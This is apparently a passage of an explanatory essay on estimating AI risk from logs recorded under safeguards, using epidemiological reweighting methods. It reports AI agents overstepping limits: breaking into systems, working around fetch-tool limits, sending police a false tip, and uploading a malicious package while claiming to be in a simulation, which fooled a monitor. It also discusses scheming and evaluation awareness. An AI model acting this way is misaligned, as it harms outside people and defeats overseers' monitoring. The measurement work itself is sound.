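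With AI systems, an automated monitor often plays the part of the quick test and human investigators that of the biopsy:

harm → monitor flags the case → investigator confirms it → recorded harm

When a monitor misses a harmful conversation, the company logs it as harmless. Suppose the monitor flags 200 of 10,000 conversations and investigators confirm that 60 of those were harmful. The company records a risk of 0.6%. If the monitor catches only 60% of harmful conversations, the true figure is 1%. If the company then raises the monitor's threshold to avoid false alarms, investigators may confirm only 40 cases. The recorded risk would fall to 0.4% because the company had weakened a safeguard.

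Investigators can estimate how many harmful conversations the monitor missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they read 500 of the 9,800 and find two harmful ones, the best estimate is that the monitor missed about 39. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about five to 140, so an audit of rare harms needs a large sample to be useful.

In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In its assessment of these incidents, Anthropic says that it first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access,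 such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The company found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The wider search is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many incidents of this kind, although about 98% of the transcripts never reached the second stage. More worryingly, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. One case cannot establish a pattern, but an analyst should not assume that the harms a monitor misses are as mild as the ones it catches.

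### Developers retrain until the failures disappear

Developers often respond to a bad test result by training the model further, which is a safeguard in itself and usually a good idea. The trouble comes when they go on using the same test to measure the risk:

test finds a failure → developers retrain → test finds fewer failures

failures that the test cannot detect → harm in use

Suppose an agent has 20 ways of causing harm, each occurring in 0.05% of tasks, and the company's test can detect 12 of them. The developers retrain the agent until the test finds nothing. If this removes those 12 failures and doesn't change the other eight, the measured risk falls from 0.6% to zero while the true risk falls from 1% to 0.4%. The agent is safer, but the test can no longer measure how dangerous it is. The true risk could be lower than 0.4% if the training also reduces the other failures, or higher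 if the agent learns to behave well only in situations that resemble the test.

Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the four incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one, and thinks that other gaps probably remain. This is evidence that the tests had a gap, but not that retraining caused it. If developers now train against the new exercise, a good score on it will be weaker evidence about the gaps they have not found than if they had kept it out of training.

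### When recorded risk is too high

Most of these routes make recorded risk lower than the risk without safeguards, but some analyses overstate risk. In the example above, an investigator who looks only at flagged conversations will report that 30% were harmful, when the true rate across all conversations is 1%.

Discarding every run that a reviewer interrupted can also inflate the estimated risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs cause harm in the first hour and none does so later. In the second hour, a reviewer stops half of the other 980 runs for reasons unrelated to danger. Excluding the interrupted runs leaves 20 harms in 510 runs, or 3.9%, although the true risk is 2%. Runs that go wrong early have no time to be interrupted, so they all stay in the data. Epidemiologists call this problem immortal time bias, and Van Geloven and colleagues warn of it in studies that keep only patients who never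 start a drug during follow-up.

A safeguard can even create the behavior that a company counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report from October of that year, groups what the company found into four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
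- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching webpages

If Anthropic lifted the limits on the fetching tool, Claude would have no limits to work around, and a forecast that counted every workaround as a harm would be too high. But Claude might fetch the same pages directly, so a forecaster who cares about what it does with those pages cannot assume that the risk would fall.

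### Records from before and after a change

Anthropic considered the impact of the cases in its October report minimal, although some involved websites run by US government agencies. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

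Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut-off will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that results from before and after the change were recorded under different safeguards. An agent without internet access cannot send a tip to the police, however willing it might be, so a fall in such incidents would not be evidence that Claude had improved.

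Pooling the two periods would understate the risk with live access. If 1,000 runs with live access produced 12 incidents and 3,000 later runs on simulated websites produced none, the pooled rate would be 0.3%, while the rate with live access would still be 1.2%. Only the earlier runs are direct evidence about an agent that browses the real web, and they come from older models. Forecasting a newer model's risk therefore requires assuming either that it behaves like its predecessors or that simulated websites are a good substitute for real ones.

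The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has made a similar change by ending its standard practice of enabling internet access during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs from before the change, in which the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately enabled and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of them (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is probably too high for a model with those safeguards, and it is not directly comparable with results from the institute's later offline tests.

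### Behavior that changes because the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a separate problem, in which the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is in a test. No safeguard needs to act at all:

signs of a test → model changes its behavior → different recorded risk

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the size of the effect as

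ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behavior in contexts that look like tests and P_D is the rate in contexts that look like ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes, or secretly works against its developers' intentions, in 5% of tests, which is below a safety limit of 10%. If the ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25% and the model fails. The researchers also prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot reveal the ED, because two models with the same average can have quite different ones.

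A test can also overstate risk. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The simulation overstated the risk if the models would not have taken those actions in a real system. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

Retraining can make it hard to separate a safeguard's effect from the effect of evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed reasoning about that situation, covert behavior increased. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models recognizing that they were being tested.

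The two problems need different remedies. Turning off a filter during a test shows what the filter was blocking, but the model may still recognise the test. Making the test look like ordinary use does not show what the filter was blocking. To separate the effects, an analyst can run the same tasks in all four combinations, with results such as these invented ones:

| Rate of harm | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use |
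|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 4% | 10% |
| Filter on | 0.4% | 1% |

The model causes harm two and a half times as often when it does not recognise a test, but the filter hides this in ordinary use by preventing 90% of the harm. Someone who compares only a test without the filter (4%) with logs of ordinary use with the filter (1%) will therefore wrongly conclude that the test overstates the danger fourfold. If the company removes the filter, the risk in ordinary use will rise to 10%.

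## Reweighting cases in which the safeguard did not act

A log recorded under a safeguard usually contains some cases in which the safeguard did not act. These cases show what happens without it, but they are rarely typical, because the tasks a good reviewer leaves alone are mostly safe. *Inverse probability weighting* corrects for this by giving each of these cases more weight the more likely the safeguard was to act on it.

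### The agent's unreviewed tasks

The invented agent's reviewer does not act on 8,200 of the 10,000 tasks, and 18.1 harms are expected in those. Simply dropping the reviewed tasks therefore gives the misleading estimate of 0.22% found earlier, which is further from the true risk of 1.09% than the recorded risk of 0.27% is.

To reweight the tasks instead, the analyst:

1. sorts them into types, using every factor that affects both the reviewer's decision and the danger
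2. works out each type's chance of escaping review, from the reviewer's instructions or from the log
3. drops the reviewed tasks and gives each remaining task a weight of one divided by that chance
4. adds up the weighted harms and divides by the weighted number of tasks

| | Routine | Sensitive | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed tasks | 8,100 | 100 | 8,200 |
| Expected harms in them | 8.1 | 10 | 18.1 |
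| Chance of escaping review | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Weight | 1.11 | 10 | |
| Weighted tasks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Weighted harms | 9 | 100 | 109 |

This gives 109 harms in 10,000 tasks, which is the no-safeguard risk of 1.09%. In symbols, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − Aᵢ) · Yᵢ / (1 − e(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of tasks in the whole log, Aᵢ is 1 if the reviewer stepped in on task i and 0 otherwise, Yᵢ is 1 if the task caused harm and 0 otherwise, and e(xᵢ) is the chance that the reviewer steps in on a task of that type. A fraction 1 − e of each type remains after removing the tasks in which the reviewer stepped in, and each remaining task counts 1/(1 − e) times, so these factors cancel. The formula does not contain k, the fraction of harm that remains after review, so the analyst does not need to know how good the reviewer is.

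Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Each harm in an unreviewed sensitive task counts as ten, so if chance produces six such harms instead of ten, the estimate falls from 109 to 69. For rare, independent harms, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value. The variance of the weighted total is therefore about 8.1 × 1.11² + 10 × 10², or 1,010, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47 to 171 harms. Only about 1,100 tasks recorded without a reviewer would give an equally precise estimate of the risk. To get within 20% of the true risk, the analyst would need about 82,000 tasks recorded under the current reviewer.

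Weighting also works for partial changes. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, describes how a payments company uses old records to test new versions of its software. The weight on each record is

π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Each case's weight is the chance that the new policy would take the recorded action a in a case of type x, divided by the chance that the old policy would. If the agent's company plans to review half of the sensitive tasks, each unreviewed one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each reviewed one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The ten harms in unreviewed sensitive tasks then count as 50, and the nine in reviewed ones as five. Adding the eight from routine tasks gives 63 harms, the same 0.63% as before, but this calculation doesn't need a value for k.

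### Exchangeability

The unreviewed tasks can represent the reviewed ones only under three assumptions. One is *exchangeability*, which means that tasks with and without review have the same underlying risk once the analyst adjusts for the measured factors.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 sensitive tasks are payments to recipients with odd-looking names. Without review, 40% of these would cause harm, compared with 2.5% of the other 800, so the total is still 100 harms. The reviewer notices the names and lets through only two of the odd payments, along with 98 of the others. If the log does not record names, the analyst still sees 100 unreviewed sensitive tasks and gives each a weight of ten. But the expected number of harms in these tasks is about 3.25 instead of ten, so the estimated risk is 0.42%, well under half the true figure, and the analyst could not detect the error from the log.

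Van Geloven and colleagues point out that only the people who made the treatment decisions can confirm what those decisions were based on. An analyst should therefore ask the reviewers what they look at. This is easier with an automated filter, because the company can look up exactly what information the filter uses and record all of it.

### Consistency

*Consistency* is the assumption that a task the reviewer left alone shows what would happen if there were no reviewer. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) lists several ways this assumption can fail. One is the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone may be watching. Users who know that a company reviews some tasks may behave well in all of them. Another is interference, where treating one case changes the outcome of another. If the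 reviewer rejects a fraudulent payment and the company then blocks the recipient, later payments become safer even when nobody reviews them. A third is a treatment with hidden versions. "Not reviewed" might cover both tasks that nobody opened and tasks that a reviewer read and let through.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents react to safeguards in this way. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well a company can use an agent's old logs to predict the effect of changing the agent. They added a gate, a rule that acts when a monitor scores one of the agent's actions as too risky. The old logs predicted the agent's behavior well when its prompt did not mention the gate. When the prompt announced the gate, 181 of 400 runs aborted, more than the logs had predicted for the same tasks.

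The experiment used open-weight models in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and it added a gate instead of removing one. Still, it suggests that an agent may behave differently just because it has been told of a safeguard. Van Geloven and colleagues consider consistency a fairly mild assumption in medicine, but the assumption seems less safe for an agent that can read about its own safeguards.

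### Positivity

*Positivity* is the condition that every type of task had some chance of escaping review. Each type doesn't also need some chance of being reviewed, because if the reviewer never steps in on a type of task, the analyst can measure its risk without the safeguard directly.

Suppose instead that the reviewer steps in on every sensitive task. No weighting can help, because the weight for these tasks would be one divided by zero and the log contains no unreviewed sensitive tasks to weight. A program that reweights the remaining tasks would report nine harms in 9,000 routine tasks, or 0.1%, possibly without any warning.

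The log does set limits on the risk without review. The reviewer missed ten harms in the 1,000 sensitive tasks, and if review never causes harm, these ten would also have happened without it. At most, all 1,000 tasks would have caused harm without review. Adding the nine harms on routine tasks puts the risk between 0.19% and 10.09%, too wide a range for most decisions.

Recording more factors makes exchangeability more plausible but often makes positivity worse. If the log included the recipients' names, the analyst could give each odd payment a weight of 100 and the others a weight of about 8 each. On average, this would recover all 109 harms. But two payments would represent 200, and in 36% of such logs neither would cause harm, in which case the estimate would be only about 29 harms.

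### Results on simulated patients

Researchers can test the method on simulated patients because they know what would have happened to each without treatment. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues did this for 15 scenarios in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017). In each scenario, they built a model of untreated risk from 1,000 untreated patients and tested it on another 1,000, some of whom received treatment. They repeated the process 10,000 times.

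In the default scenario, about 20% of patients would have had the bad outcome without treatment. Half of all patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome, and patients at higher risk were more likely to receive it. The researchers calculated the ratio of observed to predicted bad outcomes. The correct ratio was 1.00 because the model's predictions of untreated risk were right on average.

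| Scenario | Ignore treatment | Exclude treated patients | Weight, then exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 75% treated, odds cut by 70% | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strict threshold for treatment | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Strong unmeasured factor | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

When the researchers ignored treatment, a sound model appeared to overestimate risk, and the error grew when treatment was stronger and more common. Weighting the data and then excluding the treated patients corrected this. Weighting alone was not enough because it left the treated patients' outcomes in the data, and it gave a ratio of 0.79 in the default scenario.

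The table also shows that excluding treated patients worked without any weights, because the researchers were checking predictions for individual patients. Similarly, if a company predicts risks of 0.1% for routine tasks and 10% for sensitive ones, it should expect 18.1 harms in the 8,200 unreviewed tasks, and it will find that many. Exclusion fails when the analyst wants the average risk across all tasks, as in the agent example. It also leaves little evidence about the most dangerous cases, as the researchers warn. The simulation is therefore good evidence that ignoring treatment is a mistake, but only weak evidence that weighting beats exclusion.

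In the scenario with a strict threshold, 95% of patients with a risk above 18% received treatment. Individual results varied much more than in the default scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.44 compared with 0.13, although the average ratio of 0.98 looks fine. The estimate of how well the model ranked patients by risk was also the worst of any method. It averaged 0.57 when the true value was 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

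A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. In this scenario, capping them at the 98th percentile cut the standard deviation to 0.17 but raised the ranking score only to 0.60. For the agent, the same cap would make the estimate far too low, at 20 harms instead of 109, because sensitive tasks make up only 1.2% of the unreviewed ones and their weight would drop from 10 to 1.11.

The unmeasured factor caused the largest error because it affected the outcome four times as strongly as each measured factor and also influenced who received treatment. Untreated patients were at much lower risk than expected from their measured factors, and the weights could not correct for this because the unmeasured factor was not in the data. Reweighting gave a ratio of 0.38, which was worse than the 0.76 from ignoring treatment.

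Weighting that leaves out a factor is not always worse than not weighting. In the simulation, the treatment only halved the odds, so ignoring it was a moderate error. The agent's reviewer prevents 90% of the harm in the tasks it reviews, so ignoring it can be a larger error. In the example with odd names, the flawed weighted estimate of 0.42% was still better than the recorded 0.27%.

### Two corrections that the researchers reject

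Pajouheshnia and colleagues also advise against two simpler corrections. One is recalibration, which shifts all the model's predictions up or down until their average matches the outcomes in the new data. This does not work properly when treatment goes mainly to high-risk patients, because their risk has fallen more than other people's. For the agent, recalibration would divide every no-safeguard prediction by about four. The prediction for routine tasks would become 0.025%, although their recorded risk is 0.091%.

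Recalibration can also hide real faults in a model. If the new patients have more illnesses than the model accounts for, recalibrating removes the resulting error along with the effect of treatment.

The other correction adds treatment to the model as an extra predictor. But when a doctor makes a prediction, nobody knows whether the patient will later start treatment. The analyst must also describe correctly how the effect of treatment differs between patients. And the extra predictor may improve the model's performance, and then the test no longer measures how good the original model was.

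The researchers thought these arguments were enough to leave both methods out of the simulation. The arguments are convincing for testing an existing model but weaker for building a new one, because the developer can include treatment as a predictor and then set it to zero to predict untreated risk, as long as the analysis also deals with confounding.

### Safeguards that act repeatedly

A reviewer may check an agent several times during one run, and what happens early in the run affects whether the reviewer steps in later. Suppose that 1,000 runs look identical at the start, but 200 become erratic after the first few steps. Without review, 20% of the erratic runs and 1% of the calm ones would cause harm, for a total of 48. The reviewer steps in on 90% of the erratic runs and 10% of the calm ones, which leaves 20 erratic runs and 720 calm ones without intervention. About 11 of these are expected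 to cause harm, so their risk is 1.5%, compared with 4.8% for all 1,000 runs without review.

Sperrin and colleagues (2018) call this "healthy survivor" bias. Patients who stay untreated for years tend to be those whose health did not get worse. Adjusting for what doctors knew at the start cannot remove the bias, because the difference arose later. The later information cannot be used as a predictor, because nobody has it when making the forecast. Later developments may also be mediators of the treatment's effect, so adjusting for them would hide part of its benefit.

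Their solution is a *marginal structural model*, which predicts the outcome from the patient's starting characteristics and whole sequence of treatments, after weighting has removed the influence of later developments on treatment. Each patient's weight is a product over all the times k at which treatment could have started or stopped:

weight = Πₖ P(Aₖ = aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, X₀) / P(Aₖ = aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, X̄ₖ)

The denominator is the probability of the treatment decision actually made for the patient at time k, given earlier treatment and everything known about the patient by then. The numerator is the same probability given only earlier treatment and the starting characteristics X₀. It "stabilises" the weights by keeping them from becoming larger than necessary. If later developments had no effect on treatment, every weight would be 1. The analyst fits the model to the weighted data, then sets treatment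 to zero at every time to estimate the risk for someone who never receives it.

In simulations where treatment depended on risk, the marginal structural model was the only one of four methods that correctly predicted the risk without treatment. In one scenario, half of the patients were on treatment at each of two times, and doctors were to treat anyone whose risk without treatment was above 40%. The marginal structural model put 29.2% of patients above that level. The figure was 14.9% with a model that left out patients already on treatment at the start, and 2.9% with one that ignored treatment. These tests favored the marginal structural model because no factor was missing and the weights used the right variables.

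Sperrin and colleagues also applied the method to the records of nearly three million people in England, 5.7% of whom started taking statins during follow-up. This raised the share with a predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk above 10% from 22.6% to 26.2%. But the model implied that statins reduce the odds of cardiovascular disease by only about 10%, while the trials that Xu and colleagues relied on found a 25% reduction in risk. Some confounding by indication probably remained. The estimate may also be lower because the model counted everyone who had started statins as still taking them.

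Long runs also make reweighting harder for AI agents. If a reviewer steps in on a random 20% of steps, only 1.2% of 20-step runs escape review, and each of these needs a weight of about 87. Zhao and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared old logs with a new gate. The share of logged runs in which the new gate would have acted just like the old one fell from 77% to 57% as they allowed runs to last up to 40 steps. For patients, van Geloven and colleagues suggest a shorter forecast period when nearly everyone of some type eventually gets treated. Forecasting only the first five steps of the agent's run would reduce the weight to about three, but it would answer a narrower question.

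### Factors missing when the forecast is made

Sometimes the log records what influenced a safeguard, but the forecaster will not have that information when making a prediction. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, call this *runtime confounding*. Their example is a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. What the caller says affects the decision, but the software that calculates a risk score cannot process the call in time. The researchers also did not want the score to depend on race, though race may have affected earlier decisions.

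The usual approach is to train a model only on cases that received the decision in question, using only the factors that will be available later. Like dropping the agent's reviewed tasks, this underestimates the risk without treatment if treatment went mainly to high-risk cases.

Coston and colleagues propose training in two stages. Suppose the agent's log contains recipients' names, but the company wants to forecast the risk of sensitive payments before it knows the recipients. In the first stage, the analyst uses the names and finds that 40% of unreviewed odd payments and 2.5% of other unreviewed payments cause harm. In the second, they average these risks over all sensitive payments, including the reviewed ones. Odd payments make up 20% of sensitive payments, so the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 10%. Averaging over the unreviewed payments alone would give 3.25%.

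A version called *doubly robust* adds a correction to each first-stage prediction before averaging. The correction is zero for a reviewed task, and for an unreviewed task it is the outcome minus the predicted risk, multiplied by the task's weight. The estimate is right as long as either the predicted risks or the chances of review are right.

On more than 30,000 hotline calls, the usual approach had a mean squared error of 0.290, compared with 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one. The improvement seems real but depends on assumptions, because nobody could observe what would have happened under a different decision, and the errors are themselves doubly robust estimates. All three figures could be wrong if call workers relied on information that was not in the records.

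Boyer and colleagues suggest that weighting may be better than predicting outcomes directly when the outcome is very rare or when analysts know a lot about how treatment was assigned. Both are often true of AI safeguards, since serious harms are rare and the company designed the safeguard. Simple weighting also did better in Egg's work at Adyen, where its estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the results of live experiments. Direct predictions had a negative correlation. Doubly robust estimates had a correlation close to zero, probably because they used the same poor predictions.

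### Safeguards that apply to all traffic

Many AI safeguards leave no suitable cases to reweight. Refusal training is part of the model and can affect every answer, so the log contains no answers from the same model without it. Other safeguards check everything. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all tool use in the public version of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

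A safeguard that checks every case can still satisfy positivity, but such systems usually follow a fixed rule, which violates it. If a filter blocks every request with a danger score above 0.8 and allows the rest, the log will contain many unblocked requests but none that score that high. An analyst could extrapolate from scores just below 0.8, but the result would depend on a guess about how quickly the danger rises above that threshold.

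A company can record everything an automated filter uses, which helps with exchangeability, but a filter with a fixed rule violates positivity. Human reviewers are less predictable, so some dangerous cases get past them, which helps with positivity. But reviewers may act on information that nobody records, which can violate exchangeability.

Companies exempt some people from safeguards, but not typical users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts it considers higher risk, while a small group of testers gets access for advanced cybersecurity work before a wider group of defenders does. Comparing the two groups would lead to confounding by indication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much larger exemption. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not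 run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. Despite the number of unfiltered chats, paid contractors are a poor substitute for members of the public who want to build a weapon. If none of the contractors had that aim, no weighting could make them represent someone who does.

Zhao and colleagues advise companies to record AI agents' logs under the most permissive gate that is safe. Analysts can then work out what would have happened under a stricter gate that only stops runs, because the logs show everything up to the point where that gate would have acted. To assess a looser gate, they need similar cases in the logs, new runs, or upper and lower bounds on the risk.

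Those limits can be wide. The researchers tested one new gate that refused risky actions but let the agent try again, which had never happened in the 7,200 logged runs. From the log alone, they could estimate only that between 10% and 45% of runs would cause harm. When they ran the gate live, 16.5% of runs did. They did not test reweighting, because the original system let every action through, so it lacked the random variation that reweighting needs.

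### Adding random variation

A company can restore positivity by making its safeguard skip a few cases at random. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, the abstract for a talk by Manapat, describes a precedent in fraud detection. The payments company Stripe could not tell whether the payments it blocked would have been fraudulent. Adding a small amount of randomness to the system's decisions let the company estimate how accurate the system was and what payments would look like without it.

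Suppose that the agent's reviewer normally checks all 1,000 sensitive tasks, but the company lets a random 5% through without review. These 50 tasks would cause about five harms, instead of the 0.5 expected with review. One such log would give a very rough estimate of a sensitive task's risk, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. Ten such logs would narrow the interval to between 7% and 13%, but collecting them would cause about 45 extra harms.

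That may be acceptable if the harms are small payments that the company can refund. It would be indefensible for requests about biological weapons, where the company would have to test the system without real consequences or use an estimate of the safeguard's effect from elsewhere.

The chance of skipping review can vary by task. A company might skip review for 20% of routine tasks and 1% of sensitive ones, as long as it logs the chance for each task. Neither the agent nor its users should be able to tell which tasks will go unreviewed, since they might behave differently in those tasks.

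Whether a task gets reviewed may already vary by chance. For example, if a queue overflows and the reviewer misses the tasks that arrived last, those tasks may be close to a random sample. But the analyst should check whether busy periods attract different users or kinds of task.

Egg found that most software of the kind Adyen uses makes no random choices by default. Adyen could use weighting because its system already made random choices for a small share of payments, to learn which ones worked. Even so, the estimates became stable only after about a million transactions. Serious AI harms are much rarer than approved payments, so a company that skips review on a small random share of tasks may need far more data than Adyen did.

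## Combining the data with a safeguard effect measured elsewhere

Weighting requires cases on which the safeguard did not act, and many AI safeguards act on every case. A second group of corrections uses the cases on which the safeguard acted. The analyst uses an estimate of the safeguard's effect from another source to work out how much harm those cases would have caused without it. In medicine, that estimate usually comes from randomised trials.

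### Undoing the review

In 10,000 tasks, the invented agent causes 18.1 expected harms where the reviewer does not step in and 9.09 where the reviewer does. If a separate test shows that review cuts the risk to a tenth, the reviewed tasks would have caused 90.9 harms without it. Adding the other 18.1 gives the correct total of 109. In symbols:

no-safeguard harms = H₀ + H₁ / k

H₀ and H₁ are the numbers of harms in unreviewed and reviewed tasks, and k is again the fraction of the risk that remains after review. The forecast depends heavily on k:

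| Harm that review prevents | k | Harms with no reviewer | Harms with half of sensitive tasks reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 64 | 41 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 109 | 63 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 200 | 108 |

A manager might describe all three reviewers as good, but the forecasts of harm if each were removed differ by a factor of three. Measuring k precisely enough takes a large test. If the company plants 100 harmful actions and the reviewer misses ten, the 95% confidence interval for k runs from 0.049 to 0.176, and the forecast ranges from 70 to 204 harms. With 1,000 planted actions and 100 misses, the forecast range narrows to between 94 and 129. Neither range accounts for the effect of chance on the log.

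It can be easier to work out what value of k would change the decision. A company that will accept at most 100 harms in 10,000 tasks should keep the reviewer if review prevents more than about 89% of the harm. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) similarly calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to reverse a treatment's apparent effect when trial results are applied to a new population.

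This method works in two cases where weighting failed. When the reviewer chose payments to odd-looking names, which the log didn't record, weighting gave 42 harms. Dividing the reviewed harms by k gives 109, because the harms that get past the reviewer reflect how dangerous the reviewed payments were, whatever made the reviewer choose them. If the reviewer intervenes on every sensitive task, dividing the ten harms that get through by k gives 100. Both results require k to be the same for all the tasks the analyst groups together.

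### Statins started during follow-up

Xu and colleagues used this approach to estimate people's cardiovascular risk without statins. They split each person's records at the first statin prescription and fitted models of the form

hazard at time t = h₀(t) · exp(βX) · 0.75^S(t)

The hazard is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people who have not yet had one. X stands for risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and β for their effects. S(t) is 0 before the person starts statins and 1 afterwards. Confounding by indication could distort an estimate of the statin effect from the records, so the researchers fixed the effect at 0.75, matching the 25% reduction found in trials, and estimated only the rest of the model. Setting S(t) to 0 throughout then gives the risk without statins.

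High cholesterol became a somewhat stronger predictor of disease, especially at ages 60 to 70, when people were most likely to start statins. The share of men above the 10% treatment threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1%, and the share of women from 33.5% to 34.8%.

The models use the same statin benefit for every patient, regardless of how long they take the drug. The records show prescriptions but not whether patients took the pills. Xu and colleagues think the true average reduction is probably smaller than 25%, in which case their correction is slightly too large.

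In *Treatment drop-in*, a commentary on the work, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) call the method pragmatic and promising. The method avoids assuming exchangeability and positivity, but it requires the trial result to hold for the people in the records. It also treats that result as exact, although an analyst could repeat the calculation with many plausible values.

The commentary's sharpest criticism is of how Xu's team tested the models. Nobody knows when people who took statins would have had a heart attack without them, so the researchers calculated it using the same 25% reduction. For example, if the underlying rate is constant, someone who started statins after two years and had a heart attack after ten would have had it after 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8 years without them. Sperrin and colleagues call such a test partly a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, an analyst who uses a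 k of 0.05 both to forecast the agent's harms and to adjust next month's log will get about 200 each time, even if the true figure is 109.

Xu's team also tested the models on 463,017 people who did not start statins during follow-up and got similar results. That test is not circular, but it reveals little about the people who did start them.

### Three methods on the same patients

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to predict how an intervention would change a person's cardiovascular risk. It refitted the PREDICT equations to the records of 453,451 people in New Zealand aged 30 to 74.

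The simplest method changes an input, such as entering a smoker as an ex-smoker, and recalculates the risk. A second method estimates the intervention's effect from the records by weighting. It used the 110,250 people with a further visit within two years, and compared those who had made the change by then with those who had not. The third method takes the effect from published research, mostly reviews of trials. The second and third methods both multiply the original risk by the relative risk to get the predicted risk.

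| Relative risk after the intervention | Changed input | Weighting | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood-pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods roughly agree about smoking but not about blood-pressure drugs, where only the forecast using the published effect shows a benefit. For people with untreated high blood pressure, the median five-year risk was 3.9%. The forecast after starting the drugs was 2.9% with the published effect and 4.5% with weighting. Lin and colleagues consider it implausible that the drugs increase risk, and think the higher forecast is almost certainly the result of confounding that their adjustments missed.

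The weighted estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.62 and includes the published 0.73. The changed-input method can give a precise but wrong estimate. When the researchers entered the drug but left the blood pressure unchanged, it gave 1.41, with an interval of 1.30 to 1.52. More records of the same kind would narrow that interval but not correct the error.

The published effects are also an imperfect standard. The published effect of lowering cholesterol without drugs is for a fixed drop in LDL cholesterol, but the intervention in the study lowered the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their starting risk was the risk under usual care, which was already lower because many patients had started treatment. Multiplying it by a treatment effect counts some of the benefit twice. It would be the same mistake to forecast the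 agent's risk with every task reviewed by multiplying the recorded 0.27% by 0.1. That gives 0.027%, about a quarter of the correct 0.109%.

They advise trying all the methods, reporting the range and investigating any disagreement. For the agent, a k of 0.2 would mean that the reviewed sensitive tasks had a 5% risk before review, while the unreviewed ones had a 10% risk. It would be strange for a reviewer to tend to pick the safer payments, so the analyst should suspect that the test underrated the reviewer. The log alone can't show whether it did, because the 10% is based on only ten harms.

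### Forecasting harms that nobody has recorded

Dividing by k doesn't help if the log contains no harms, because the result is still zero. Logs usually contain no harms from catastrophic misuse, so a forecaster has to estimate that risk from its parts.

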